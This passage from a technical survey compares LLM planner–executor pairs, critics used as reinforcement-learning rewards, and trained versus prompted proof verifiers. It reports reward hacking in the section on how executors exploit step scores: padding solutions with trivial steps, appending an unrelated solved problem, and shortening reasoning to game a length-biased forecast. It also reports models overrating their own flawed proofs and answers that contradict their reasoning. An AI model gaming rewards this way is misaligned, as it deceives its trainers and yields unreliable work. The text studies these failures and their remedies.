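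Training the planner clearly helped, since the untrained one added only 2.6 points on GSM8K. But the untrained planner was a very small model. Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the plans used in training, was not one of the planners compared at test time, so the results don't show how much of the gain a strong untrained planner would have provided.

Two other features of the mathematics result are reasons for caution. The small planner was already better than the executor before training, so it may have learned to solve the problems and pass on most of the working, since the judge's rule forbids only the final answer. The executor's starting score is also lower than the 75.9% that Huang and colleagues measured for the much older GPT-3.5. If some of the first answers were right but in the wrong format, as in several experiments on self-criticism, a structured plan could have raised the score without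 improving the reasoning.

The third project, *rSIM* by Chen, Li and Niu, did include a strong untrained planner. Before each step of the solution, the planner chooses one of nine strategies, such as breaking the problem down, checking a result or stopping. The baselines include a 70-billion-parameter Llama prompted to choose among the same strategies. In the table, the executor is also an untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama, so training changes only the planner. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, TheoremQA asks questions that require applying theorems, and FinanceBench has 150 questions about finance.

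| Planner | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 90.5% | 68.9% | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Untrained, 3B | 79.1% | 90.5% | 68.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Untrained, 70B | 84.0% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Trained, 1B | 83.2% | 91.7% | 71.8% | 39.0% | 49.3% |
| Trained, 3B | 86.3% | 92.1% | 72.7% | 41.8% | 50.7% |

The trained 3-billion-parameter planner beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter one on three benchmarks and lost on two, by margins of at most 3.2 points. Prompting a large planner therefore achieved most of the gain without training. Training made the small planner about as useful as the large one, much as it did for small critics that find errors.

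In the paper's most striking result, a 1-billion-parameter executor's score on MATH rose from 30.6% to 57.0% with a trained planner of the same size, but only to 33.3% with an untrained 70-billion-parameter planner. The comparison heavily favours the trained planner because the executor was trained along with it. Chen and colleagues could not measure how much of the gain came from the planner by training the executor alone, because ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO failed to converge on it.

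An untrained planner also has to be strong to help a weak executor. Without training, the 70-billion-parameter planner raised a 3-billion-parameter executor's accuracy on MATH from 48.0% to 55.5%, while a planner the same size as the executor lowered it to 46.4%. But the large model scored 77.0% on MATH when it answered alone, so the executor gained only a small part of that ability from the large model's choice of strategies.

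### When the stronger model should do the whole task

Lingam and colleagues give a condition for when a guided executor is the better choice. Let V be the expected reward and T the expected cost of an attempt. The guided pair is preferable if

V_large − V_pair < λ · (T_large − T_pair)

where λ converts money into reward. If a right answer is worth *v* dollars and a wrong one nothing, λ is 1/*v*, and the pair wins when *v* times the accuracy it gives up is less than the money it saves.

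In the insurance test, Haiku with an adviser averaged 80%, while Opus alone got every claim right. The pair cost about one cent less per claim but was 20 points less accurate, so it would be the better choice only if the value of a correct decision, *v*, were less than five cents. Sonnet at medium effort was both cheaper and more accurate than the pair, so it would be the better of the two at any value of *v*.

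The BrowseComp figures are more favourable to the adviser. The pair scored about 17 points lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less, so it is the better choice if a right answer is worth less than about five times the cost of a Sonnet attempt. That could suit a company that runs many low-value searches. Sowietzki and colleagues' software-repair experiment falls in between, since the pair cost about half as much as the stronger model alone but fixed fewer bugs.

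Lingam and colleagues also relate the loss in accuracy to the share of plans that the executor carries out successfully. They assume that a successful execution is as good as the large model's own work. For a task with a single right-or-wrong answer, the planner and executor then fall short of the large model's accuracy by at most the share of plans that fail. If the executor carries out 95% of the plans successfully, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. A correct plan that is too hard for the executor to follow counts as a failure, which is why they train the planner against a specific executor.

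The stronger model also costs less when it does less work on each task. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched its predecessor, Fable 5, at high effort on a coding benchmark for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from lower prices for reading stored text, but at equal prices it would still have been about 40%. In the insurance test, raising Sonnet's effort from low to medium corrected its remaining errors at no extra cost.

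Storing the instructions, so that Sonnet didn't have to reprocess them for every claim, cut its cost further, from 5.0 to 2.3 cents, and Sonnet still got all ten claims right in both runs. An adviser is therefore worth comparing with a single capable model whose effort and stored text have already been adjusted for cost. The adviser is most likely to do better on long tasks, where one short consultation can guide many thousands of tokens written by a cheaper model.

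## Experiments with critics as the reward in training

Plans and critiques use tokens every time a user asks a question, but a critic that supplies the reward during training uses none afterwards. The main alternative in these experiments is a rule-based reward that compares the final answer with a known one.

### From rewards to weight updates

Most of the experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a training method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The executor writes a group of attempts at the same problem, each attempt gets a reward *r*, and the method converts the rewards into advantages:

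A = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four attempts at the pencil problem end in 78, 98, 58 and 78. A rule-based reward gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation of these rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so the update makes the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and the tokens in the two wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one update. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would be zero and the executor would learn nothing from the problem.

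Step scores change how credit spreads within an attempt. The version in *DeepSeekMath* normalises the scores of all steps in the group together, and a step's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that step to the end. In the example, suppose the second attempt goes wrong at step three and the third at step two, and the critic gives 0 to everything after a mistake.

| Attempt | Step scores | Outcome advantage | Step advantages |
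|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 2.70, 2.02, 1.35, 0.67 |
| 98 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1.62, −2.29, −2.97, −1.48 |
| 58 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | −3.78, −4.45, −2.97, −1.48 |
| 78 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 2.70, 2.02, 1.35, 0.67 |

The largest penalty in each wrong attempt now falls on the step that contains the mistake. The correct steps before the mistake still get negative advantages, because their totals include the later scores. However, all four attempts begin with the same correct step, and its advantages add up to zero under either scheme.

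PPO, GRPO's predecessor, trains a value model alongside the executor, and the value model is typically about as large as the executor. GRPO saves memory and computation by dropping the value model, but it still needs a way to score answers. *DeepSeekMath* used a fine-tuned critic for this, while later GRPO runs often used a rule. A paper that calls its method "critic-free" may therefore mean only that it has no value model.

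### Trained critics and known answers

In *DeepSeekMath*, a 1.3-billion-parameter model did better on two benchmarks when GRPO used a score for each step than when it used one score per solution. Both kinds of score came from trained critics, so this comparison doesn't show how either would compare with rewards based on known answers. Another method in the same experiment did use known answers, and it did worse than GRPO. But the critic may not be the reason for the difference, because that method only reinforced right attempts, while GRPO also makes wrong attempts less likely.

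In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) kept the known answers and added a critic. The critic in their method, PRIME, is the implicit PRM described in the theory section, which needs only outcome labels for training. After each batch of attempts, a rule marks the final answers, and PRIME uses the marks both to reward the executor and to update the critic. Without these updates, the critic would become less reliable as the executor's solutions change. Updating it with step labels estimated from continuations would take about ten times as many samples.

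Compared with outcome rewards alone, PRIME improved accuracy on hard mathematics problems by 6.9% and used training samples 2.5 times as efficiently. It must have reduced compute by less than that, since a second language model has to score and learn from every batch. Cui and colleagues also report an average gain of 15.1% over the model before reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning without the critic would have produced much of that gain.

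Other training runs from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, make the advantage look less certain. *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects results in which a PRIME run averages 46.3% over five mathematics tests, while two runs without step rewards average 43.5% and 50.1%. The training recipes differ in other ways that evidently mattered at least as much as the step rewards. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) warns that implicit rewards for single tokens are noisy and often generalise poorly.

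*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used no known answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked every solution 16 times. For each solution, the researchers kept one written check that matched the majority verdict on every step. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter critic on these checks and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter executor. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics tests. The last column, calculated from the paper's scores for each test, averages 16 answers per problem, which reduces the effect of luck.

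| Source of reward | One answer | Average of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Known answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Critic that marks steps without giving reasons | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Critic that explains each mark | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The runs start from the same fine-tuned model and use GRPO on the same 17,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, but they differ in compute. The best critic writes a full check of every attempt, while comparing an answer with a known one takes almost no compute. Producing the critic's training data also took about a million checks by the larger model. The description of the training setup does not give a common rule for when to stop each run.

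The name "process reward" is misleading here, because the winning reward was only the critic's final yes or no on the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues suggest that checking each step first improves that verdict. Such a critic can also reject a right answer that the executor reached by bad reasoning, which a comparison of answers can't do. But its ability to find errors doesn't explain the result, because the critic that explained its marks scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, lower than the 67.5 of the critic that gave no reasons.

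These results don't show that the critic had to be fine-tuned, because Rahman and colleagues did not use the 32-billion-parameter checker directly as the reward. The untrained rewards they did test failed badly. When they rewarded agreement with the majority answer, training went well for about 150 steps, until the executor learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Rewarding confidence failed at about the same point, when the executor began to write confident wrong answers.

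*GRPO-VPS* (2026) derives step rewards without training a critic, using changes in the executor's beliefs as it writes. With executors of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, these rewards led to higher accuracy and shorter solutions than rewards from a trained critic made by the company Skywork.

### How executors exploit step scores

Rahman and colleagues saw reward hacking when they added step scores to the critic's verdict:

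reward = 0.4 × (share of steps marked correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the verdict is yes, otherwise 0)

The pencil solution that ends in 98 has two correct steps out of four, so it gets a reward of 0.20. Adding six obviously correct steps, such as "each box holds 24 pencils", brings it to eight out of ten and raises the reward to 0.32. GRPO then magnifies the difference. If all four attempts in a group fail and the other three get 0.20, the padded one has an advantage of +1.73, which is more than a right answer received in the earlier example.

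The executor in *SPARK* learned this strategy. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but later took 39, splitting simple additions into several lines. Its reward kept rising, but this reward design led to the lowest test accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

Another design divided each step's score by the number of steps, so the executor put its whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues then tried keeping an attempt's advantage only on steps where it agreed with the critic's mark, so that correct steps in a failed solution were not penalized. This reached 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. Step scores can therefore help, but this design also led to padding unless the reward penalized extra steps.

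Critics that judge the whole solution can also be exploited. Without strict rules on format, the executor learned to add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it gave a wrong answer to a question about walking times, then multiplied a matrix correctly and received full reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell almost to zero. The remedy was a fixed check that the output contained exactly one answer and no text after it. A rule that compares the answer with a known one would not have rewarded the matrix answer.

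Adding up step scores, as in the *DeepSeekMath* formula, creates a similar incentive to pad, because each extra approved step raises the advantage of the steps before it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that summing also magnifies the critic's errors, so the executor learns to repeat steps the critic overrates. PURE, a method the survey covers, transforms the step scores to counter this and combines them with a reward for the final answer. Using the lowest step score instead of the sum would remove the benefit of padding, since another safe step can't raise the minimum. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that step feedback can make reasoning needlessly long unless something constrains the solution as a whole.

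Another defence is to retrain the critic on the executor's latest solutions, as PRIME does after every batch. *DeepSeekMath* also reports gains from updating its critic during training, mostly in the first round. *VeriGate* (2026) starts from the same problem and tries to add step rewards to GRPO without losing the reliability of answer checks. DeepSeek-R1's developers also gave reward hacking as one of their reasons for leaving PRMs out.

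### Learning from written criticism

GRPO has no training signal when every attempt in a group fails. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions, and training on eight times as many questions made no significant difference. When given written step-by-step critiques, the model corrected at least one answer on 55% of the questions it had failed. When told only that it was wrong, it did so on 7%, and adding the right answer did not help further.

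When all attempts at a question fail, their method, Critique-GRPO, has a critic comment on them and the executor rewrite them. It adds a few of the rewrites to the group, choosing correct ones if there are any, and trains on the enlarged group. In good rewrites, it gives extra weight to tokens that the executor would rarely have written by itself. In the runs with written critiques, the critic's verdicts also replace the answer check as the source of rewards. The table shows the average over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with Qwen2.5-7B as the executor.

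| Feedback on failed attempts | Source | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | – | 41.2% |
| "Incorrect" | Answer check | 44.6% |
| "Incorrect", plus the right answer | Answer check | 45.3% |
| Written critique | Llama 3.1 405B, prompted | 46.8% |
| Written critique | GPT-4o, prompted | 47.1% |
| Written critique | DeepCritic 7B, fine-tuned | 48.0% |

This is the most direct comparison between fine-tuned and prompted critics in training. The fine-tuned critic's lead over GPT-4o is 0.9 points, and two of the eight tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so the difference could easily be chance. Fine-tuning again made a small critic about as useful as a much larger prompted one. With Qwen3-8B as the executor, training worked about as well without an outside critic. The model averaged 68.1% after training on its own critiques and 68.3% with GPT-4o's, compared with 63.8% for ordinary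 GRPO.

The critiques account for only part of the gain over ordinary GRPO. When the researchers added the changes one at a time, removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model added 1.5 points. Criticism added 0.6, choosing better rewrites 0.7, and the extra weight on unlikely tokens 3.1. The last two changes depend on having rewrites to learn from, so criticism may contribute more than 0.6 points. The method uses extra compute for critiques and rewrites, but the plateau in ordinary training suggests that longer GRPO training would not have closed the gap.

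### A forecast as the reward

The value model that GRPO discards can serve as a critic. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter executor on about 560,000 attempts marked against known answers. The value model learned from those marks, so its forecast at the end of a solution estimates the probability that the answer is right. They then froze the value model and used its forecast as the only reward in further training.

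Longer solutions got lower raw forecasts even when they were just as correct, and the executor exploited this by cutting its reasoning by 73% within 100 steps. The researchers corrected the forecast for length and used a fixed threshold to turn it into a reward of 1 or 0. This reward matched the answer check on 93.4% of the 512 attempts used to set it. With the length correction but no threshold, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak with known answers, and then declined as the executor exploited the remaining bias.

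After 300 more steps on the same problems from the same starting model, the executor trained on forecasts averaged 41.1% over four tests, and the one trained on known answers averaged 41.8%. But the starting model already scored 40.0%, so there was little room for the two rewards to produce different results. Each training step took 28% less time with forecasts, not counting the 800 steps of ordinary training that produced the value model.

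Unlike an answer check, the forecast can score a solution before the executor finishes it. A limit of 4,096 tokens left about half of the attempts unfinished. Under that limit, training on forecasts did slightly better on average than training on known answers, and it took 264 GPU-hours instead of 327. A limit of 1,024 tokens was too short, as fewer than 1% of attempts finished and validation accuracy fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

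When the training problems have known answers, a fine-tuned critic is optional for final-answer accuracy. The best one in *SPARK* gained about four points over an answer check but required much more computation, and prompted critics produced similar gains in Critique-GRPO. A critic is much more useful without known answers, because the simple substitutes in *SPARK* collapsed. It may not need fine-tuning, though, since the prompted critics in Critique-GRPO also supplied the reward and led to nearly the same accuracy as the fine-tuned one.

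### Sound reasoning under outcome rewards

An outcome reward pays the same for a right answer whether the reasoning behind it is sound, careless or irrelevant. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what this does to the reasoning. Their first measure, causal importance, cuts the reasoning off after each token and asks how far the model's probability for its final answer still has to move:

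CIR = average over *k* of JS( *p*_k , *p*_T )

Here *p*_k is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens of reasoning, *p*_T is the probability after all of them, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures the difference between the two. If the model gives 78 a probability of 0.95 before any reasoning and throughout it, the score is zero. For the second measure, sufficiency, GPT-4o-mini receives the reasoning with any statement of the answer removed. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer with and without seeing the question.

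Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

The declines don't necessarily mean that training damaged useful reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well or better, so those tasks probably never required written reasoning. Causal importance also penalises checking, because a solution that reaches its answer halfway through and spends the rest confirming it scores about half as much as one that reaches its answer at the end. Neither measure tests whether individual steps are correct.

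Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested the reasoning steps in chess, because a program can check many of the claims a player makes about a position. They first fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples with a fixed format, in which the model lists candidate moves, what each one captures, and the estimated chance of winning after each, then picks the best. During reinforcement learning, a simple program extracted these claims and compared them with the rules of chess and the analysis of a strong chess engine. The reward combined move quality with claim accuracy, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong most often.

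The researchers also tried the method on GSM8K, where the program checked the arithmetic. In the table, "consistency" is the share of solutions whose final answer agrees with the model's reasoning. In chess, a solution is consistent if the model picked the move it had rated most likely to win.

| Model and task | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, claims checked too | Consistency before | Consistency, outcome reward | Consistency, claims checked too |
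|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | 53.4% | 53.6% | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | 54.1% | 54.5% | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 76.0% | 76.3% | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

Under the outcome reward, the second model played far better than before but contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Checking the claims restored consistency with no loss of accuracy. The effect on individual steps varied more. The outcome reward made estimates of winning chances worse in chess, but the share of correct arithmetic on GSM8K rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%. The paper's abstract, however, describes a decline. With claims checked, the share of correct arithmetic reached 90.5%.

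These gains are partly expected, because the tests measure the same claims that the reward targeted. In a more independent comparison, three general models, prompted as judges, rated explanations of chess moves on a five-point scale. At equal accuracy, Qwen3-8B scored 3.4 when its training included the checks and 2.6 when its training used only the outcome reward. The model trained with checks had also learned from examples of well-organised analysis, which may explain some of the difference.

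In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer lowered performance on abductive tasks, which require finding the explanation for a set of observations. Giving a weight of 0.2 in the reward to matching a reference chain of reasoning reversed the decline.

Outcome rewards therefore need a supplement if people will rely on the reasoning as well as the answer. None of the remedies in these three papers required a critic fine-tuned to judge reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised both of their measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them, without reducing accuracy. But a program can check only claims that are easy to extract and have a definite right answer, such as captures and sums. Mathematical proofs contain few such claims,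 and a trained critic supplied the reward for DeepSeekMath-V2, a later model trained to write proofs.

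## Proof writing: trained and prompted verifiers compared

A mathematical proof has no final answer to match against a key, so choosing among proofs or rewarding a model for writing one requires a critic that judges the argument itself. Papers on proofs usually call this critic a verifier. Some proof-writing systems prompt a general model to act as the verifier, and others train one. A system of each kind reached the same score on the same contest.

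### Huang and Yang's prompted loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, changed no model's weights. They wrote a set of prompts and ran them on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils that requires full proofs. A single model does all the work:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer and asks for partial results instead of guesses.
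2. The model reviews and extends its draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think for at most 32,768 tokens per call and nearly always ran out on the first draft, so this step gives it a second budget.
3. The same model, now prompted as a verifier, checks the solution step by step and lists the faults.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the list and deletes faults that aren't real.
5. The model revises the solution using the list, and the loop returns to step 3.
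6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times in a row, and abandons one that keeps showing serious faults.

The verifier's prompt requires it to report faults without correcting them or filling gaps, and to classify each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of logic. An example is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D, which fails when A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0. The verifier then skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The verifier assumes such a step is true and continues checking.

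Later work suggests why the ban on repairs matters. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) found that verifiers often filled in a missing argument themselves and then approved the proof as if its author had written it.

The loop solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests, had asked each model to choose the best of 32 of its own solutions. The chosen solutions earned 31.6% of the points for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok and 38.1% for GPT-5.

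Best-of-32 already uses the model as a prompted critic, so the comparison is between using a critic to select solutions and using one to revise them. Huang and Yang did not match the compute of the two methods, and they ran the whole loop repeatedly to get a correct solution. They also didn't measure the verifier's accuracy. Their impression was that it seldom missed a critical error but sometimes objected to steps a mathematician would accept.

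The better evidence comes from a contest for university students held after the loop's code was released. MathArena ran the loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored it at 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. The extra compute may account for part of that gain.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's trained verifier

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained their verifier on experts' scores for whole proofs, with no step labels. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then lists the faults and gives a score. If its score is s′ and the experts' is s, its reward is

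R = R_format · R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. A verifier can give a flawed proof the right score, cite a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward. The team therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating becomes a third factor in the reward:

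R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality also supplied the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

The team next trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier's score as the reward. They found that when this model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could still repair the flaws once the verifier had pointed them out. To make its self-assessments more accurate, they changed the reward to

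R = R_format · (0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z)

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z is R_score times R_meta, now applied to the model's assessment of its own proof. If the meta-verifier gives the assessment's reasoning a full score, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
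| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A model gets no reward if it rates its own fatally flawed proof as perfect, a small reward if it reports the flaw, and a much larger one if it fixes the flaw before answering.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the marking. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If the check confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a score of 1. The team sends unclear cases to experts or discards them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a less automated procedure, in which several models must agree on a label and people audit the results, and reports that it cut annotation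 work by a factor of more than 12.

For the hardest problems, the final model runs a large search. It writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight analyses of it (preferably ones that found faults), and writes a revision for every pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. If every revision also gets 64 checks, one round requires 32,768 checks.

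Expert graders gave the system full credit on five of the six problems at IMO 2025. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

### What the equal scores leave open

| | Huang and Yang's loop | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training for judging | None | Expert scores, then automatic ones |
| Checks a proof must pass | 5 | 64 |
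| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The tie shows that a system can reach this level without a fine-tuned verifier. We can't tell from it whether the two verifiers are equally good, because the systems used different proof-writing models and different compute. Neither team tried the other kind of verifier with its own proof writer. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier also supplied the reward during training, while Huang and Yang's did not.

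Huang and Yang have a model check its own proofs, but in a separate call where it sees only the finished solution, which may make it less likely to excuse its own errors. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, report that this separation helps. With suitable prompts, a model that no longer sees its earlier thinking can recognise flaws that it missed while writing. They suggest that it may miss them at first because training rewards guessing and bluffing, or because a long train of thought makes a wrong conclusion look well supported.

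Feng, Trinh and colleagues' system, Aletheia, runs on Google's Gemini Deep Think and has a generator, a verifier and a reviser. According to Google DeepMind (2026), Aletheia outputs a candidate solution if the verifier finds it correct, and sends it to the reviser if it needs minor fixes. On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored 93%. Deep Think alone, with the same base model, scored lower at every amount of compute tested, including amounts larger than Aletheia used. Extra compute therefore can't explain Aletheia's gain, although it might explain the gain in Huang and Yang's experiment. Feng, Trinh and colleagues credit the separation of roles and the prompts, though the base model had also been trained extensively in mathematics.

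Aletheia can also report that it failed to solve a problem. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and was right on more than 82% of those. It also answered four open questions posed by Paul Erdős, although most of the open Erdős problems it solved turned out to be fairly elementary. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in FirstProof. InfoQ (2026) reports that its developers nevertheless found it more prone to error than human experts.

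### Testing the verifiers directly

A few studies compare trained and prompted verifiers on the same proofs. The result most favourable to training comes from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They collected proofs of university-level theorems, had mathematicians mark about 2,000 of them, and used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model as a verifier. The table gives results on 94 proofs kept out of training. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

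| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B model, prompted | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | 65.0% | 75.8% | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |
| 35B model, trained | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| 35B model, trained, must pass 8 checks | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Training raised the 35B model's score by almost 18 points with a single check, putting it well above two much stronger general models. This comparison may favor the trained verifier. Its training data included other proofs of problems from the same benchmark, so it may have learned something about those particular problems. The prompted models also did not get eight checks.

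Much of the trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 comes from accepting more valid proofs. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often objecting to omissions that mathematicians consider normal. A verifier can learn from expert marks how much detail experts expect. The largest single improvement in training, from 66.4 to 79.1, came when the team added about 1,200 repaired proofs as examples of correct work. Prompted models, including GPT-5.5, had checked those repairs.

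The same experiments support DeepSeek's use of a meta-verifier. At an earlier stage of training, rewarding the verifier for its reasons as well as its verdict raised balanced F1 from 66.4 to 69.0. On the full benchmark, the share of invalid proofs that general models caught fell by an average of 12.3 points when their reasons also had to match the experts' analysis.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) found that a better prompt could replace training. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model checking contest proofs had an F1 of 37.2 with an ordinary proof-checking prompt. Reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-marked proofs raised this to 68.8. A stricter prompt, apparently the one from Huang and Yang's loop, gave 69.3 without that training, and training with the stricter prompt lowered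 the score to 65.4.

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested the verifiers on problems with known final answers. Before training, 60.4% of the solutions the verifier accepted had the right answer. After training, 62.6% did, a difference within the noise. They conclude that training mostly changed how strictly the model graded and did little to improve its understanding of the mathematics. Errors in the labels may have limited what it could learn, since the human markers were right only about 90% of the time.

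A strict prompt that helps one model can harm another. When Naik and colleagues gave the same strict prompt to GPT-5.2, its accuracy fell by as much as 27.3% because it rejected too many correct proofs. They then searched for a better set of prompts and settled on twelve calls per proof. Five use a general grading prompt, and seven use specialised prompts that check, for example, whether the proof applies its theorems correctly. The verifier accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of olympiad proofs, this method raised the average of a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy on valid and invalid proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%, which was better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

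The search needed hundreds of human-graded proofs, so the method uses labelled data even though it changes no weights. One prompt the search produced reverses Huang and Yang's instruction by telling the model to repair the proof first, then reject the proof if the repair was more than trivial.

### Rejecting a proof after one failed check

Both Huang and Yang's loop and DeepSeek's search require a proof to pass every check. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this pessimistic verification in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* and compare it with majority voting, which hardly helped. If each check has a 30% chance of detecting a subtle error, a majority of seven checks will detect it only 13% of the time, but at least one will 92% of the time. This calculation assumes independent checks, and it holds less well when they tend to miss the same errors, as the theory section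 explains.

They tested three versions without training any model. The simplest repeats the same check on the whole proof. Another goes through the proof once, with each call focused on a few lines. The third, progressive verification, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds a fault. With up to seven progressive checks, GPT-5-mini caught 82% of flawed olympiad solutions, compared with about 66% for a single check, but it accepted only 85% of correct solutions, down from 92%.

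Pessimism works badly with a weak verifier, because one invented fault is enough to reject a good proof. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which a small Qwen model rejected a proof that human markers considered correct, and 18 of its objections were baseless. For GPT-5, only 2 of 20 such objections were baseless, and 9 identified serious errors that the markers had missed. A weak verifier therefore needs a defence against invented faults, such as a meta-verifier. The missed errors also mean that human marks, which serve as both training data and test labels, are less reliable than they look.

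They also ran a loop similar to Huang and Yang's on IMO 2025, using the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored 13 out of 42 points when it answered directly, 17 in a loop with twelve repeated checks per proof, and 22 with progressive verification, which also used fewer tokens than the repeated checks (985,000 against 1.31 million). Verification helped, but the best score was still below the 35 points that Huang and Yang's five complete solutions would have earned. Their repeated runs may explain part of the difference, as may stricter marking.

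### The Nemotron recipe

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested how fine-tuning changes a verifier inside a full system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system uses NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. Official graders gave its proofs 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

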